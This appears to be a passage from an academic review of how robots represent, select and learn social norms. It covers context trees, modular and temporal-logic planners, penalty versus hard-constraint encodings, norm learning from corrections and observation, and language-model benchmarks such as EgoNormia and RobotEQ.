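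The saving depends on how many norms can be active together. The last column assumes that any two can be, but never three.

| Norms | All possible sets | Sets of at most two norms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 466 |

Adding a norm also becomes easier. An eleventh would require 11 new policies, one for the norm alone and ten for its pairs with the others, and the existing 56 would not change.

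If active norms conflict, the program removes the lower-priority ones before it calculates the penalties. As a side effect, the removed norms no longer influence the plan at all. Suppose the robot has to rescue a child from the bathroom and could go through an empty hallway or an occupied bedroom, and both routes take the same time. If the program has removed every privacy norm because the duty to rescue has higher priority, the robot has no reason to prefer the hallway.

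A designer who connects this planner to the context tree also has to reverse one of the priority scales, because the highest priority is 1 in the 2018 paper but 7 in the survey ratings the tree is based on.

### Loops

Each policy assumes that the set of active norms will not change, so the robot can get stuck between two policies. Suppose it has to carry a parcel from the hall to the garden, either by a short route through the bedroom or by a longer one through the kitchen. A privacy norm becomes active when the robot reaches the bedroom door. In the hall, the robot uses the policy without norms, which sends it to the bedroom. At the door, it switches to the policy with the privacy norm, which sends it back through the hall towards the kitchen. But in the hall the norm is inactive again, so the robot returns to the bedroom door.

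Krishnamoorthy and colleagues have the robot detect such loops by checking whether a state-action pair repeats. If one does, the robot stops switching and uses a single policy that includes every norm involved in the loop. In the parcel example, this is the policy with the privacy norm, and it takes the robot through the kitchen.

The repair works only if this policy already exists, which the published algorithm doesn't guarantee. The algorithm computes joint policies only for norms that apply in some of the same states. If a bedroom norm and a kitchen norm together cause a loop, the algorithm will have skipped the policy the robot needs, because no state falls under both norms. The program could compute the missing policy when the loop occurs, but the robot would have to wait for it.

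A similar method in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) computes one policy for each context, using that context's ranking of objectives, and merges them into a global policy. If the merged policy contains a cycle, the method changes the policies of the lower-priority contexts to remove it. For the parcel robot, this would fix the loop before the robot reaches the bedroom door.

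### Tests on roads and random problems

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated map with four parallel highways. The car's state was its position and orientation, and the norms covered driving direction, speed limits, a stop sign and a hospital emergency. The car drove fast until it reached a highway with a low limit, then slowed down. During the emergency, a higher-priority norm let it drive fast everywhere and ignore the stop sign.

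In another scenario, with only the direction norms, the car drove towards the second highway, turned round and reached its goal by the third. It wasted time because it could not foresee the direction norm on the second highway, which the policy it was using did not include. The repair did not apply because the detour was not an endless loop. The 2019 thesis leaves this scenario out.

The researchers also generated random planning problems and averaged the results of 50 trials. The full model's computing time grew exponentially with the number of norms, and a computer with 128 GB of memory could not solve the full model with more than 20 norms. The modular method's computing time grew polynomially if the researchers limited how many norms could interact. For example, when at most two norms interact, doubling the number of norms roughly quadruples the time.

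The modular policies earned somewhat less reward than the full model, which the researchers tentatively attribute to loops. A policy that ignored norms did much worse as the number of norms grew. But the reward combines progress on the task with penalties, so a lower reward could mean that the modular robot broke more norms or just that it took longer. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for robots that must follow unstated social norms, avoids this problem by evaluating the goal and the norm separately.

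In a footnote, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that their method turns into the full model if all norms interact. This may be a problem in a household. Traffic norms often apply only on particular roads, but the ten norms in Li and colleagues' survey include safety, honesty and consideration, which can be active in any room. With ten norms, a computer could still store all 1,024 policies. With 30, it would need the method to reduce the number of policies. The random problems don't show how often household norms overlap.

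### The child and the stove

Krishnamoorthy's Minecraft simulation of the stove fire combined the modular method with the context tree. If the child approaches the stove, the robot switches from the policy for putting out the fire to the one for protecting the child, and switches back once the child is safe. If the child walks to the window instead, the robot keeps working on the fire. The child is in a burning kitchen in both cases, so a rule based only on who is in which room could not produce both sequences. The context tree distinguishes approaching the fire from standing elsewhere, and the robot chooses its policy based on that distinction.

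The thesis says the robot "cached" the norm to put out the fire while it helped the child, but describes no separate memory for suspended norms. The robot resumes the norm only because it can see that the stove is still burning. A real robot that had taken the child into the next room might not see the stove, so it would need to remember the fire.

A single MDP with suitable penalties could also find the right order if its states included the fire and the child's position. The thesis doesn't compare the two designs, so the simulation shows that the tree and the policies work together, but not that this task needs a context tree. The simulation also scripted the child's behaviour, so it didn't test the harder problem of a child who runs back towards the stove.

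### Norms in temporal logic

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) write each norm as a weighted formula in temporal logic. The formula includes the context in which the norm applies, so the robot needs no separate program to activate it. For example, one formula requires the robot not to talk until a person has stopped talking.

An MDP's transitions depend only on the current state, so the planner needs another way to track a norm that depends on the past. It converts each norm's formula into an automaton, a machine whose state records what has happened so far, and combines all the automata with the MDP. At every step, the robot can keep or suspend each norm, and each step of suspension adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The planner minimises the total discounted penalty. Since every norm is in the model from the start, the planner can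 account for the privacy norm at the bedroom door in advance and have the robot take the kitchen route immediately.

The planner was tested on a simulated vacuum robot. The weights were 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for preventing injury to people. In the simplest scenario, the robot occasionally stops cleaning to recharge, because a flat battery would end its cleaning permanently. The table shows the other three scenarios.

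| Situation | What the robot does | Cost | Cost of an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle could damage the robot | Waits until the puddle evaporates | 2.97 | 200 for vacuuming it up |
| Broken glass could injure a person whom the robot cannot warn | Vacuums up the glass and damages itself | 200 | At least 5,001 for leaving it for one step |
| Broken glass could injure a person who is on the telephone | Interrupts the call with a warning and leaves the glass | 103.96 | 200 for vacuuming it up |

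The last decision depends on the discount factor, which was 0.99. At that value, the penalty for a permanently dirty floor is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points, and the interruption adds 3.96. With the same people and norms but a factor of 0.999, the penalty for the dirty floor would be 1,000 points, so the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether later violations should count for less.

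The time and memory the method needs grow exponentially with the number of norms, so Krishnamoorthy calls it impractical for real systems. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest reducing both by selecting the norms that are likely to be relevant. A context tree could select these norms, but the robot would then lose some of its ability to foresee norms.

Explicit norms also let a robot justify its decisions. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), a shopping robot's user wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one and buys the glasses. If the user asks why it didn't bring everything, the program constructs an alternative plan in which the robot takes both but pays only for the watch. It then compares the norms that each plan breaks and answers that stealing the glasses would be worse than leaving the watch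 behind. The path through a context tree can explain why a norm was active, but not why the robot rejected another plan.

In a study with 89 people, these explanations were easier to understand than vague answers or literal translations of the formulae, and gave people a better sense of how the robot makes decisions. People also trusted the robot more than one that gave literal translations. The gain in trust over vague answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.060), although Kasenberg and colleagues report their hypothesis about trust as confirmed. The method assumes that actions always have predictable results, so it cannot yet explain a violation caused by bad luck.

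### Penalties or hard constraints?

Krishnamoorthy treats norms as soft constraints, which a robot may break if it accepts the sanction. A hard constraint removes every plan that breaks the norm. Jackson and colleagues' planner uses hard constraints and rejects a command if no permitted plan exists.

Whether a penalty restrains the robot depends on its size relative to the reward for the task. If arriving is worth 1,000 points instead of 100, driving fast gains the car about 91 points, so a penalty of 20 no longer slows it down. The designer would have to adjust the penalties whenever the reward changed, or the car would speed when a delivery was urgent. A hard constraint doesn't need this adjustment, but it can leave the robot with no action it is allowed to take.

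Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, encoded the same norm in both ways. A simulated robot patrols a warehouse and should not enter a square occupied by a person. In an easy layout, a short detour is enough to avoid people, but in a difficult one, the detour makes the patrol exceed its move limit. The last column of the table gives the number of reasoning steps the planner needed.

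| Layout | How the norm was encoded | Avoided people | Completed the patrol | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Prohibition | Yes | Yes | 5,055 |
| Easy | Cost of 2 | No | Yes | 587 |
| Easy | Cost of 9 | Yes | Yes | 5,915 |
| Easy | Cost of 2, raised if there is time for a detour | Yes | Yes | 6,928 |
| Difficult | Prohibition | Only by not moving | No | 3,639 |
| Difficult | Cost of 5 | No | Yes | 1,448 |
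| Difficult | Cost of 9 | No | Yes | 14,654 |
| Difficult | Prohibition, relaxed if no plan exists | No | Yes | 3,913 |

When disturbing people had a low cost, the robot did it even when it could easily have gone around them. When disturbing people was strictly prohibited, the robot failed the difficult patrol. The relaxed prohibition seems the best of these encodings, because the robot first looks for a plan that disturbs nobody, then for one that disturbs one person, and so on. The robot also needed far fewer decisions with this encoding than with a cost of 9. But someone has to decide which prohibitions can be relaxed. Jones and Wray let the patrol override a courtesy, but a norm against injuring people should not be relaxed to complete a patrol.

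Another compromise is to rank norms so strictly that no gain on a lower level can justify a loss on a higher one, as with the shopping robot's ban on stealing. In *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2018) similarly used levels of severity, along with duties that arise after a violation, to plan for teams of agents.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, point out that an agent with strictly ranked norms may give up its task and all its other norms to slightly reduce the risk of breaking the top one. For example, if a household robot has a one-in-a-million chance of bumping into a child whenever it leaves its charging station, a strict ranking could keep it there permanently. They therefore let a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a marginal loss on a higher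 one, and demonstrate this in the video game Pac-Man.

### Learning and supervision

That Pac-Man agent uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. The agent doesn't need a complete model of its surroundings, but the designer still has to turn the norms into numbers. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses logical rules to derive a penalty for each violation. Rewarding compliance isn't equivalent, because an agent would also earn rewards for complying with a norm that isn't in force. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) replaces rewards with penalties because an agent could otherwise delay finishing its task to collect more rewards.

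In the 2024 version, designers had to find the penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent when norms changed. A successor, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), treats each norm as a separate objective to address both problems. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the reward represents only the robot's mission, and logical constraints limit how the robot pursues it. This method doesn't yet deal with conflicts between norms.

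A designer can also leave the policy unchanged and add a supervisor, often called a shield, that filters the robot's actions. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes two types. One removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. The other checks the agent's choice and replaces a forbidden action with a safe default. The right default depends on the context, since stopping is reasonable outside an occupied bathroom but not when the robot should be leading a child away from a fire.

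*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) goes beyond a list of forbidden actions by using a moral module to work out which types of multi-step action the robot has reason to perform. A guard then checks whether each proposed step fits one of these types. If the robot does something wrong, a human or another system can tell it what it should have done and why. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises shields for being all-or-nothing and proposes graduated corrections for norms that are hard to specify exactly, such as privacy.

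Even a strict filter depends on accurate information. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot arm pushed a cube across a grid of nine squares. The central square was forbidden unless the cube first went to a yellow square for authorisation. One version of the planner discarded every action that it predicted would break a rule, another penalised such actions, and a third ignored the rules. Each version made 400 attempts.

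The filtering planner obeyed the rules in 64.7 per cent of its attempts, 5.9 times as often as the planner that ignored them. The planner with penalties reached its goal far more often than it obeyed the rules, but it used a single default penalty value, so the result is weak evidence about penalties in general. The filtering planner broke the rules in about a third of its attempts, partly because it misjudged where the cube was or where a push would move it. Adding a safety margin of 0.04 raised compliance to 88.7 per cent, and more attempts reached the goal.

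Some of these failures may come from how a violation was defined rather than from perception. The planner seems to have checked the predicted position of the cube's centre, while the researchers counted a violation if any part of the cube entered a forbidden square. If the margin is in metres, it is almost half the width of the 0.09-metre cube, so even with perfect perception it would have covered most of the distance from the cube's centre to its edge. Waldner and colleagues note that a ban on a square can refer to the cube's centre or to the whole cube, and that the choice drastically changes how often the robot complies.

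## How do learned rules and language models decide which norms apply?

Families rarely write their norms down, so a robot may have to learn them from corrections. When a cleaning robot reaches for a mug, for example, someone may say "Don't, that's Casey's!" *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) identifies three pieces of information in this remark: Casey owns the mug, the robot must not pick it up, and the reason is that it belongs to Casey. The paper presents a system for the robot Baxter that learns from such corrections and stores owners, permissions for single objects and general norms separately.

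### Learning who owns what

A general norm in this system looks like this:

*forbid trash if ownedBy any*

One norm forbids the robot to throw away an object if somebody owns it, and the part after "if" is the activation condition. All the norms are prohibitions, and the robot may do anything that no norm forbids. Because the robot is often unsure who owns an object, it calculates the probability that the condition holds. If it is 75 per cent sure that Alexis owns a wallet, and knows of no other possible owner, the prohibition on throwing the wallet away has a strength of 0.75. The robot obeys a prohibition if its strength is above a threshold that the user has chosen.

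The robot learns from one correction at a time:

- If a person forbids an action that no rule covers, the robot starts with a rule that has no conditions. It then adds conditions until the rule covers the forbidden object and few objects that people have allowed.
- If a person allows an action that a rule forbids, the robot narrows the rule to exclude that object, while keeping as many of the forbidden objects as it can.
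- If a person states a rule directly, the robot checks it against earlier examples and adds conditions where they conflict. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may only mean while they are using it.

Suppose people stop the robot from throwing away Ana's red block and Ben's blue block, but let it throw away a red block that nobody owns. A ban on throwing away owned blocks fits all three cases, while a ban on throwing away red blocks would wrongly allow the robot to throw away Ben's block and stop it from throwing away the unowned one.

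The robot also has to predict owners. A statistical model estimates them from an object's position and colour, and from when each person last handled it. A correction can then sharpen the estimate through Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For example, say the robot knows the ban on throwing away owned objects, and gives Alexis a 30 per cent chance and Blake a 20 per cent chance of owning a photograph. Owners can share an object, so if the two chances are independent, the probability that somebody owns it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. When a person forbids the robot to throw the photograph away, the probability that Alexis owns it rises to

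1 × 0.3 / 0.44 = 0.68

and Blake's rises to 0.45. The 1 is the probability of the ban if Alexis is an owner.

A surprising correction could also mean that the robot's rules are wrong. Tan and colleagues use a rough test to decide between these explanations. If more than 10 per cent of people's instructions conflict with the current rules, the robot looks for new rules. Otherwise, it keeps the rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

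They tested the system in a simulation with 20 blocks and three people who each owned five blocks. The robot had to learn not to throw away owned blocks, not to pick up one particular person's blocks and not to collect red ones. The table shows how often the learned rules were right, averaged over 100 trials.

| Blocks with known permissions | Owners known for certain | Owners known with 40 to 80% certainty |
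|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

Tan and colleagues compare these figures with 58.3 per cent for a robot that assumes everything is allowed. That baseline is too low. For each action, about three quarters of the blocks had the same answer, so a robot that always gave the more common answer would have been right about 75 per cent of the time. The learned rules were hardly better than that with permissions for only five blocks, but clearly better with ten.

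In another test, the robot had to throw away every block the norms allowed it to, and a person corrected each mistake. It made 6.32 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. A robot that refused to throw anything away would have made only five mistakes, but it would not have cleared any blocks or learned anything. By the end, the learned rules were right 87.7 per cent of the time.

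One user stopped the real Baxter from throwing away his block, and the robot later refused to throw it away for a second user. But when the second user claimed to be the only owner, the robot threw the block away. A user can therefore get around the norm by lying. A safer robot would check with the first owner, at least before an action it cannot undo.

### Relations between people and things

Krishnamoorthy's context tree would be awkward to use for ownership norms because its factors describe the whole scene, such as the type of person present. Two mugs on the same table can belong to different people and fall under different norms. To represent ownership among 20 blocks and three people, the tree would need 60 yes-or-no factors, one for each pairing of a block and a person. A new block would add three more, and no survey participant would have rated a scenario that included it. The rule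 about owned objects, however, covers a new block as soon as the robot estimates who owns it.

A designer could avoid this by adding a single factor, "owner of the object", and searching the tree separately for each object. That works for one relation the designer anticipated, but less well for a norm such as "throw something away only if its owner asks you to", which depends on whether the speaker is the owner. A rule with variables can state this norm once for everybody, while a tree needs a branch for each person or another special factor.

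Tan and colleagues' short rule notation cannot express it either, because the notation refers only to the object and its owner. The ban that protected the first user's block makes no exception for him, so the robot would presumably refuse if he asked it to throw the block away himself. The system also cannot represent borrowing, which depends on time, and it does not resolve conflicts between norms.

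### Learning from what people avoid

Baxter needs someone to correct it. Malle, Bello and Scheutz doubted that a robot could learn norms only by watching, partly because there is usually nothing to see when people obey a prohibition. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) partly address this problem by comparing what people do with what they could have done instead.

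They write a norm as a deontic modality, a task that serves as the context, and a step or state that the norm requires or forbids during that task. One of their examples forbids passing through London while travelling. The robot looks for such norms as follows:

1. It watches a sequence of actions and infers which task the person is carrying out.
2. It lists every step the person took as a possible obligation during that task, and as certainly not forbidden.
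3. It uses a planner to find other ways to reach the same goal.
4. It lists the steps that occur only in those alternatives as possible prohibitions.
5. It repeats this for more people. It drops a possible obligation when somebody carries out the task without that step, and a possible prohibition when somebody takes the step.

Suppose people flying from Aberdeen to Paris can change planes in London or Amsterdam, and ten travellers in a row choose Amsterdam. The robot then lists both a ban on London and a duty to go through Amsterdam. It cannot tell which is the real norm, and perhaps neither is, because London may just be more expensive. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost can produce false norms.

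This basic version assumes that nobody breaks a norm, so a single traveller who changes in London makes the robot drop both candidates. An extended version is supposed to tolerate violations by counting the evidence for and against each norm and comparing the ratio with a threshold. But the published algorithm never adds to the count against an obligation. After ten trips through Amsterdam and one through London, it therefore treats changing in London as both forbidden (ten observations for, one against) and obligatory (one for, none against). A final check deletes both norms in every contradictory pair, so the ban still disappears after one violation. Counting each trip that avoids London as evidence against an obligation to change there would fix the problem.

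Oren and Meneguzzi have not evaluated the version that includes context. They mention an unpublished simulation of drivers on a road network, in which an earlier version found the forbidden and obligatory places and actions as long as every driver complied. It also found many false obligations when it had few observations. The method needs a complete library of the ways people can carry out each task, which is realistic for a road network but much less so for a home. It considers only the current task as context, so it could not learn that a norm depends on whether a guest is present.

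### Answers without an activation condition

A language model can judge an action without looking up a stored norm or testing an activation condition. The robot's software sends the model a description of the robot's role, the scene and a possible action, along with a question about whether the action is proper. The model calculates which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in its training text, and outputs an answer such as "improper". A vision-language model can do the same from a picture or video. Engineers can add retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the situation and inserts them into the prompt.

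*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos filmed from the viewpoint of a participant in the scene. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the norm of keeping a safe distance conflicts with the norm of helping. The model chooses the best of five actions, then the best reason for it, and also marks every acceptable action. A program generated most of the options by altering details of the real scene, which made the wrong ones plausible. Two people checked every question.

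| Who answered, and from what | Best action and reason both right |
|---|---|
| People | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, from video | 53.7% |
| o3-mini, from a written description | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o, from video | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o, from a written description | 21.0% |
| Same option every time | 25.3% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not measure what current models can do. The comparison between video and text is still useful because many robots turn a scene into words or symbols before they select norms. GPT-4o did much worse with a written description than with the video. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that language is fundamentally limited in conveying information such as spatial relations and visible emotions. But o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, did slightly better with the same descriptions than GPT-4o did with the video, so the descriptions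 must have contained much of what a model needs to choose well.

*RobotEQ*, from May 2026, tests models on what a robot should do rather than what a person should do. It has 2,035 scenes shown from a robot's viewpoint, 1,812 of them computer-generated images and 223 photographs, in settings from fish farms to weddings. In one task, the model classifies each of 3,171 possible actions as proper or not. In the other, it is given an image with four marked areas or paths and selects those that are appropriate for a purpose, such as crossing a room without disturbing a photographer. At least three people labelled each item, and the majority label counts as the correct answer.

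The main score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for proper and improper actions so that the more common answer does not dominate. Averaged over generated and real images, GPT-5.5 was the best model at judging actions, scoring 73.9 compared with 89.6 for people. Choosing places was harder, and the best model, Qwen3-VL, a small open model, scored 60.5, compared with 55.6 for GPT-5.5 and 84.4 for people.

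The gap between GPT-5.5 and people in judging actions looks smaller when the comparison is with individual people instead of the majority. On the generated images, GPT-5.5 gave the same answer as a randomly chosen annotator 70.7 per cent of the time, and people did so 81.0 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority on 73.7 per cent of the actions in these images, but a program that approved of everything would agree with the majority on about 63 per cent of the actions in the whole dataset, because that share of them is proper.

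### Adding written norms to the prompt

The role-specific norm documents in *RobotEQ* have nine parts, including emotional awareness, safety and timing. The table shows macro-F1 for judging actions in the generated images, with and without the document for the robot's role.

| Model | Without document | With document |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash | 60.3 | 69.2 |
| GUI-G2 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
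| Qwen2.5-VL | 61.9 | 64.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 72.2 |

The documents helped the weaker models, in one case by almost nine points, but made practically no difference to the two strongest. They also raised the cost of a GPT-5.5 answer from 2.1 to 3.1 cents. The strongest models probably gained so little because they already knew the general norms and had trouble applying them. For example, GPT-5.5 approved of a pharmacy robot that used a harsh command to keep a child away from dangerous medicine, but the annotators wanted a gentler response. It also rejected closing the bedroom door for a man who was changing with it open. An instruction to protect privacy doesn't specify whether a robot should keep away from the door or close it.

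Rezaei and colleagues retrieved similar cases instead of general norms. When GPT-4o received the five most similar examples from the rest of the benchmark, its score rose from 39.8 to 49.2 per cent. Five random examples raised it only to 41.3 per cent, so most of the gain came from the similarity of the cases rather than from seeing how the questions work. On videos from a robot's camera, the number of correct answers rose from one to five out of 11, but this test is too small to show much.

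Similar cases may therefore be more useful than general norms, since they show how people applied a norm in a particular context. But GPT-4o is much weaker than GPT-5.5, and weaker models also gained from the role documents. To find out whether cases help more, researchers would have to give both kinds of text to the same strong model.

A robot constitution is a written set of general rules for a robot's behaviour. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues worked on generating such rules in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which *RobotEQ* lists among the benchmarks focused on safety or navigation. If a constitution doesn't state when each rule applies, the model must work that out from the scene. The results with role documents suggest that general rules alone would do little to help the strongest models do this, although a constitution could still help by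 telling a model which norms its owner wants.

### Having a language model propose the conditions

A language model can also help to write explicit norms, which a simpler program then applies. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to help build *NormBank*, a collection of 155,423 norms. They started with 129 settings, such as a bus or an amusement park, and had GPT-3 list the roles people have in each setting and the things they might do there. Paid annotators then specified the conditions under which each behaviour is expected, okay or unexpected. For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected from the dentist, or from a patient who is checking in.

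Such an entry is close to an activation condition, and norms have 2.63 conditions on average. Combinations of conditions matter because they can reverse a judgement. It is usually fine for a waiter to drink soda, or for someone to drink soda while working, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. A robot that learned a separate rating for each condition would get the last case wrong.

The labels are harder to use because annotators could mark a behaviour as "expected" either when duty requires it or when people are very likely to do it. The label therefore combines prevalence with normative demand, which Malle, Bello and Scheutz distinguish. A designer would have to separate the two before treating "expected" as "obligatory".

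Ziems and colleagues also tested whether language models could write the conditions. The model received a setting, a behaviour and a label, and had to describe a situation in which the label would be right. Human judges accepted 61.1 per cent of the situations from a late version of GPT-3, and 46 per cent of those from BART, a smaller model trained on the collection. They accepted 55 per cent of those written by the annotators. The larger model's situations were about as good as people's, but a robot should not use situations from either source without a review.

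GPT-3 may have scored higher partly because its outputs kept to conventional situations. They also tended to leave out conditions. Both models generated the norm that a homeowner is expected to leave the backyard gate open, but only BART's output mentioned that the homeowner might be working outside. Omitting that condition from a robot's knowledge base would be a serious error, because the norm would stay active at night and when nobody is home.

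Ziems and colleagues suggest using a classifier to catch such errors. Their best one correctly labelled 75.4 per cent of unfamiliar combinations of setting and behaviour. But the classifier and BART learned from the same annotators, so they probably share some mistakes. A person who knows the household would be a more independent check. Newer projects keep people involved, for example through the role documents in *RobotEQ* and the 2025 repair tool for SLEEC rules.

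Alternatively, the model can supply the facts and the rules can make the decision. Before opening the curtains, a care robot could ask a vision-language model whether the resident is dressed and pass the answer to the curtain rule. Rezaei and colleagues' error analysis supports this design. In a sample of 100 tasks, they attributed over 70 per cent of the models' errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25 per cent to perception. The robot would still be vulnerable to wrong facts, as Jackson and colleagues' planner was.

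### Coverage, consistency and culture

The main argument for using a language model is that it covers many situations. The context tree came from 15 scenarios, and Tan and colleagues' robot learned norms for three actions. But a language model gives some answer for every scene in *RobotEQ*, including kinds of scene that nobody has written a rule for. When a robot meets a guest in the kitchen for the first time, an answer that is right three times out of four may be better than reusing the norms for a stranger.

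A language model's answer can change even when the relevant facts stay the same. A rule such as *occupied → keep_out* gives the same result whether the robot learns that the room is occupied from a camera or from a person. A language model receives the whole prompt, so the wording, the camera angle or an irrelevant detail may affect its judgement. In *RobotEQ*, nearly all the models tested did worse when the researchers blurred the images or distorted them as a fisheye lens would, and the fisheye distortion lowered performance the most. Some of this loss is reasonable, because a distorted image can hide facts that the norm depends on. A fairer test would use pairs of descriptions that give the same facts in different words. The benchmark scores do not show how often a model's answer would differ within such a pair.

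Engineers can partly reduce the problem. *RobotEQ* set the models to choose the most likely word at each step, which removes most random variation between runs, but rewording a question can still change the answer. A robot could word the same question in several ways and, if the answers disagree, ask a person. Updates can also make judgments inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71.5 for judging actions, slightly below the 73.2 of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 66.9, below the 68.9 of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a supplier replaces a robot's model, the robot may start to judge familiar situations differently, even though nobody in the household has changed a norm.

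Explicit rules are also sensitive to wording, but mainly when someone writes them. Storing *undressed* instead of *dressed* reversed what the curtain robot did when it lacked information. A designer can find and correct that fault once, but new wording may change a language model's response at any time.

The benchmarks also represent only some people's norms. All the annotators for *EgoNormia* and *NormBank* lived in the United States. The *RobotEQ* annotators had advanced degrees and backgrounds in AI, and its researchers acknowledge that the labels may reflect the annotators' own boundaries rather than general principles. Some Chinese and American ratings diverged widely in Li and colleagues' survey, so a model that agreed perfectly with American annotators could still offend a family in China.

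*NormBank* lets annotators make the country a condition of a norm, so the norm can apply in one place and not in another. But the annotators have to know the country. One recorded that people in Cambodia honour their ancestors at the Cambodian New Year, and another, who seems not to have known the custom, marked it as unexpected. It may be better to let each household state its own norms in a prompt. The results with reversed house rules in *LUDIUS* suggest that models would follow even unusual norms, but a prompt cannot cover norms that the household never thought to mention.

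### Can people trust the explanation?

If a robot refuses to throw away a photograph because of the rule *forbid trash if ownedBy any*, it can report the rule and its estimate of who owns the photograph, which are the actual reasons for its decision. A language model generates an explanation of its answer the same way it generates any other text, and the reasons it gives may not be what determined the answer.

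The *EgoNormia* results show that a model can pick the best action without picking the best reason for it. The model o4-mini picked the best action in 60.2 per cent of cases, but both the best action and the best reason in only 50.0 per cent, so about one in six of its right actions came with a wrong reason. These scores do not show why the model chose those actions, which Rezaei and colleagues state they did not set out to study. Models had to pick the reason people would consider best, and a model could do that without having used that reason to choose its action.

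The same doubt applies to their finding that most errors come from reasoning about norms. They classified the errors by reading the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. If a model misread the video and then wrote a fluent argument about politeness, a reader could easily mistake the misreading for an error in reasoning about norms. This possibility weakens the case for letting a model supply the facts and a rule make the decision.

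Researchers can check an explanation without seeing inside the model. If a robot says it kept quiet because a baby was asleep, they can show it the same scene with the baby awake and see whether it still chooses to keep quiet. They can also change something the explanation did not mention, such as the colour of the cot. If the robot's choice depends on the cot's colour but not on whether the baby is asleep, the explanation is false.

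The rule a robot actually used to make a decision can still be wrong. When Tan and colleagues gave their system little information, the rules it learned often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones, even where they predicted the right permissions. For example, a robot might accurately report that it left a block alone because the block was red, when people had stopped it because the block was Ben's. But Ben can read that rule, see the mistake and tell the robot the right one, which the system can add to its rules.
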